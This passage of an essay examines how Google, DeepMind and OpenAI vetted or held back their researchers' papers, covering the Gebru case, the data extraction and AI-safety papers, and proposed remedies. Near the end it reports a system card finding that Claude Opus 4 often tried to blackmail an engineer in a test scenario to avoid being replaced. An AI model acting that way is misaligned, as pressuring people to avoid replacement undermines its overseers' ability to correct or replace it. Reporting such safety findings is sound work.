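This could help researchers who did not know which rules applied. But the promise covers only most papers, and the ones that had caused trouble were already a small minority. Dean also told researchers to expect firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other experts in the company.

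These two accounts are compatible, since Google could exempt most papers and examine the rest more closely. The notable addition is the product teams, which Reuters did not list among the departments that researchers had to consult in 2020. They know how a system works and can catch factual mistakes, but they also have the most to lose from a critical paper about it. Product leaders were among those who had objected to Gebru's paper.

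In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, published at the end of the year, Google wrote that "after a prominent researcher left" it had updated its research review "to increase consistency and transparency". It had also appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures. Google did not name Gebru or explain whether the list of subjects still existed, who settled disagreements, or whether authors could now see objections in writing. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a paper like "Stochastic Parrots" would have fared better under the new rules.

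The same document shows that Google's executives took the paper's subject seriously. Their senior review council considered large language models in 2021 and decided that research could continue "cautiously", but Google should not launch such a model without a full review against its AI Principles.

Google's next widely reported change to its publishing rules had a different motive, competition with OpenAI. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dean told researchers to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. He said OpenAI had been keeping up with Google by reading its papers.

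## What does the case show about research inside AI companies?

Critics have drawn three conclusions from the affair: that Google altered papers for reasons unrelated to science, that it hid true findings, and that nobody should trust research on AI's harms from a company that sells AI. The third is the broadest, and accepting one does not require accepting the others.

### Did Google alter papers for non-scientific reasons?

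A good first test for censorship, which Mitchell described to Dave and Dastin, is whether the company blocked work on grounds that good peer reviewers would not accept.

A good peer reviewer might have raised some of Google's objections, such as that computer scientists had misused a legal term or that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper needed better energy figures. But no good reviewer would want YouTube taken out of a paper on recommendation systems, or "concerns" changed to "considerations". The claim is well supported for the training data extraction paper, because Carlini listed the lawyers' demands. It is probably also true of the recommendation paper, and has the least support for the paper that mentioned Google Translate.

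The test is too strict on employers, though. A company can have good reason to keep trade secrets, contracts and pending lawsuits out of print, but peer reviewers would never raise these because they don't know about them. Google wanted its papers to count as science, so it needs a stronger defense than the one some people give, which is that it pays for the work and decides what appears under its name. That defense would be enough if the documents were press releases.

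A fairer version of the test might be whether the company could print its reason in the paper. It could disclose that it left out a customer's data without harming the paper, but disclosing that it left out a product because the result was embarrassing would discredit the paper.

Later complaints from inside Google vary in quality. The Next Web's *Google channels Big Tobacco with dystopian research censorship* (2021) relayed Business Insider interviews in which one researcher described lawyers going through papers "like English undergrads reading a poem". The lawyers reportedly crossed out references to fairness and bias. The article also says that scientists had to change their results, a much more serious charge than any about the three papers. But that charge comes from an unnamed person, through a hostile opinion piece that gives no example, so it is weak evidence.

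El Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a professor who also worked part-time at Google, complained under his own name. According to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Google refused in January 2022 to let him publish a paper on the weaknesses of very large models. Its reviewers wanted substantial changes, which he declined to make. He released the paper through École Polytechnique and resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons.

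*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. Training averages the adjustments that many users' data suggest. If a model has *d* adjustable numbers and a user supplies *m* pieces of data, that user's average typically misses the true value by about σ√(*d*/*m*), where σ measures how much the data vary. Since *d* is enormous and *m* is small, honest users' contributions differ so widely that a fake user is hard to spot among them. Methods that protect each user's privacy, or limit the damage a fake user can do, therefore reduce accuracy.

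A fair reviewer might have wanted changes to this paper too. Its theorems are about estimating averages, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, without proving it, that securing a large model is unlikely to be easier. They also call for a moratorium on premature deployment, which is a policy opinion. Still, The New York Times reported that an executive presentation at Google later warned of similar privacy problems, so the company evidently did not dismiss the subject.

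### Did Google hide true findings?

The evidence from 2020 for this claim is weak. All three papers appeared, their reported measurements are not in dispute, and co-authors at other institutions published the legal discussion on a blog. "Stochastic Parrots" and El-Mhamdi's paper also appeared. Readers mainly lost the authors' own judgement of how serious the problems were.

Each of these papers also had an author with a post outside Google, who could publish without the company's permission or at least talk about what had happened. A paper written entirely by Google employees has no such author, so the known cases may be the ones in which suppression was least likely to succeed.

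The same problem affects the best argument in Google's defence, which is that three cases are very few among hundreds of papers. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that Google rewrote everything. But both numbers leave out studies that researchers never began or submitted, and most of the published papers contained nothing for the company to object to.

A long list of publications can hide restrictions on publishing. Carlini left Google DeepMind, the lab formed when DeepMind and Google Brain merged in 2023, after seven years with the company. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that to outsiders "it might look like I've been publishing just fine", but he had managed it only by being willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". A well-known scientist can do that, but a junior one might give up, and the abandoned paper would not appear in a count of publications.

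Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his immediate managers. He kept the details of his complaints private, so it is impossible to judge any particular decision. He did say that scientific papers should be free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", much the same complaint he made in his 2021 email about the lawyers' edits.

A few weeks later, the Financial Times published more specific allegations. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, citing the same report, adds that DeepMind held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, look worse than its competitors. DeepMind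 replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

If the scientists are right, Google has withheld true findings because they were unflattering. Their account is stronger evidence than anything from 2020, even though the sources are anonymous.

### Secrecy, safety and reputation

The Financial Times' sources described several motives, which cause different kinds of damage. Suppose a lab compares its model with a rival's in ten tests, wins five and loses five. If it delays all ten results for six months to protect a commercial secret, outsiders learn the truth late. If it blocks only the losses, outsiders wrongly conclude that its model always comes out ahead, even though nothing in the published papers is false.

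Google's reported decision in 2023 to withhold research from OpenAI was mostly about secrecy. It was bad for open science, but it applied to favorable findings as much as unfavorable ones. The "positive tone" comment and the blocked comparisons, by contrast, were about protecting Google's reputation.

Safety can be a better reason for withholding research, because describing a security flaw may help attackers before anyone has fixed it. DeepMind also blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' systems. ITdaily reports that it wanted to avoid appearing "hostile", though safety might have justified the decision. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions OpenAI's models as one of the subjects. Protecting a rival's reputation is odd for a company, and it suggests that some managers simply wanted to avoid quarrels.

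Reputation can also matter inside a company. In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended against releasing Bard, the company's new chatbot. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Jen Gennai, who directed the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to release an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. Whoever is right, this edit was potentially more serious than a softened adjective in a published paper, because executives were about to decide whether to launch Bard.

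### Similar complaints at OpenAI

Google is not the only company whose researchers have complained. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024. He said that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on everything he cared about. His complaint is milder than an accusation of censorship, and it could apply to any famous institution.

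In December 2025, Wired reported on OpenAI's economic research team. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company had become "more guarded" about publishing bad news, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and at least two people had left over it. The team had recently published an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The team's head reported to the executive in charge of global affairs, who was known for his skill at damage control.

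Tom Cunningham, one of the economists who left OpenAI, wrote a farewell message describing a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's shorter version overstates this by making it sound as if the team had already become one. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Both accounts could be true, because a team can take on more subjects and still avoid the awkward ones.

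### Can outsiders trust company research at all?

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, thought Google had sent critical researchers a clear message: "We're not going to tolerate it." She told Simonite that she expected a sharper split between research at institutes like hers and research inside companies. Whittaker had left Google in 2019 after clashing with its managers, so she knew the company well but was hardly neutral.

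Deborah Raji, a Mozilla Foundation fellow whose early career Gebru had encouraged, concluded that "true accountability needs to come from the outside". Her point holds even if every company paper is honest, because publishing a fault does not oblige anyone to fix it.

Simonite compares the case with chemicals and mining, where independent experts are sceptical of industry-funded research on pollution. In AI, company researchers have been central to the study of harms from the beginning. Anyone can sample a river downstream of a factory, but the evidence about an AI product is often on the company's own computers.

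Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru, who will hold Big Tech* uses YouTube to show how much this matters. Outsiders can check which videos the site recommends, but they cannot see how recommendations depend on a person's viewing history, how often people follow them, or what would happen if YouTube changed the software. When outsiders publish criticism anyway, companies tend to attack their methods without mentioning that better methods would need the company's help. The article acknowledges that academics are sometimes wrong. It also discloses that Facebook and Google give money to Brookings, which shows that outside research is not always independent of the companies.

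The Next Web makes a harsher comparison, with tobacco companies, citing a 2007 study of how their lawyers vetted in-house science and told scientists not to publish damaging results. Google's lawyers also vetted science, but they let the main result of the extraction paper through. The allegations about DeepMind in 2025 are closer to the tobacco case, though a poor score for Gemini is far less serious than evidence that a product kills people.

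Microsoft is the best counterexample. Gebru was working there in February 2018 when she and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published Gender Shades, a study of software that guesses people's gender from photographs. Products from Microsoft, IBM and others were nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru had given her bosses little warning that the study included Microsoft. A product manager questioned her about it, but she faced no other pushback. The research lab then put a newspaper article about the study on its homepage, with her photograph.

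Simonite explains that Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from the business to protect researchers' freedom. This suggests that how a company organises its research matters more than whether it makes a profit. But one study can't prove this. Gebru had begun advising Buolamwini before joining Microsoft, and face analysis probably mattered less to Microsoft than search did to Google. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the rest of one of its largest ethics teams, though that team advised on products, and the company said hundreds of other people still worked on ethics.

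Companies also publish embarrassing material voluntarily. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document on the model's safety tests. Anthropic reported in the card that the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced. It published this at the time when it had most reason to show the model at its best. Reports like this are hard to reconcile with the idea that company research is just advertising, although the company still decides what to report and when.

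A measurement that outsiders can repeat deserves trust, no matter who paid for it. The extraction attack on GPT-2 was such a measurement, because the model was public. A company's overall assessment of its own product deserves less trust, and a lack of bad news from its researchers is very weak evidence that there is none.

### Possible remedies

In April 2021, several founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their papers and how. This would take little effort, and it addresses a problem for collaborators. Jack Clark, formerly of OpenAI, asked why anyone would work with Google knowing there was "some invisible group of people who will get inside our research paper". But if every paper carried the line "reviewed by the legal department", readers would soon ignore it. Stating what the reviewers had required would be more useful,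 though it would still reveal nothing about papers that were never published.

Journals could also demand more from authors outside companies. In Daily Nous' *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, philosophers whose open letter had about 170 signatures at the time asked for better rules on conflicts of interest. They noted that technology companies fund AI ethics through university centres, fellowships and consulting, but did not claim to know that the companies had captured the field.

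The editors of the AI ethics journal also wanted whistleblowing channels inside corporate labs. VentureBeat reported that Google Walkout for Real Change preferred legal protection and urged Congress to strengthen it for AI researchers. Legal protection is the better safeguard because complaints made through an internal channel may reach the managers who blocked the paper. Both measures suit a concealed danger better than a dispute over wording, since few people would risk a career over a word like "considerations".

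Outside co-authors have the best record so far of getting research published despite company pressure. They got the legal analysis of training data extraction published, and Emily Bender could publish "Stochastic Parrots" regardless of what Google told its employees to do. OpenAI now brings university economists onto its research team part-time to lead their own work. How valuable this is depends on whether the economists can publish results the company dislikes.

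Independent funding removes the employer's veto, and Gebru set out to raise money for her own research institute after leaving Google. But funding doesn't give researchers access to the companies' internal data and systems. Simonite notes that government and charitable money is far smaller than the companies' budgets, and that few institutions can gather the data and computing power for comparable work. Independent funding would help most with research on public models and least with questions like the one about YouTube.

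### Choosing between a company and an outside post

Critical research is still possible inside a company. The Ethical AI team persuaded Google to stop Gmail's suggested replies from assuming that an engineer was "he", and helped convince it to limit a face recognition service to public figures and vetted media customers. Outsiders would have struggled to do either. People deciding where to work also face fewer jobs and much lower pay outside the big companies, particularly if they don't have a doctorate in computer science.

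Freedom to publish at an AI company is probably less secure than it looks to researchers when they join. Carlini, for example, called Google Brain a dream job in 2018. That freedom tends to shrink as research gets closer to an important product, and a merger or a new competitor can change the rules for everyone.

He nevertheless moved to another AI company, Anthropic, initially for a year. He had considered starting a nonprofit or applying to universities, but he wanted to influence models before their release and thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. He could also easily leave if the job went badly. He spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from founders to junior staff. He admitted receiving assurances that other applicants might not get, and advised readers to "never trust a company completely".

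Applicants with less bargaining power can still ask specific questions:

- Who can stop a paper, and must they give the authors written reasons? Gebru received none.
- Can the communications, policy or product teams block a paper, or only comment on it?
- How long can approval take, and what happens if nobody replies?
- If an author refuses a change, can the paper appear under another affiliation? El-Mhamdi had a university post to fall back on.
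- Which recent paper made one of the company's own products look bad, and can the applicant speak to its authors?
- Will the company put its answers in the contract?

Former employees may answer more freely than a recruiter would. Applicants for a post at a university or nonprofit may want to ask whether any funder sees drafts before publication, and whether a company that supplies data or access to its models can review the resulting papers.
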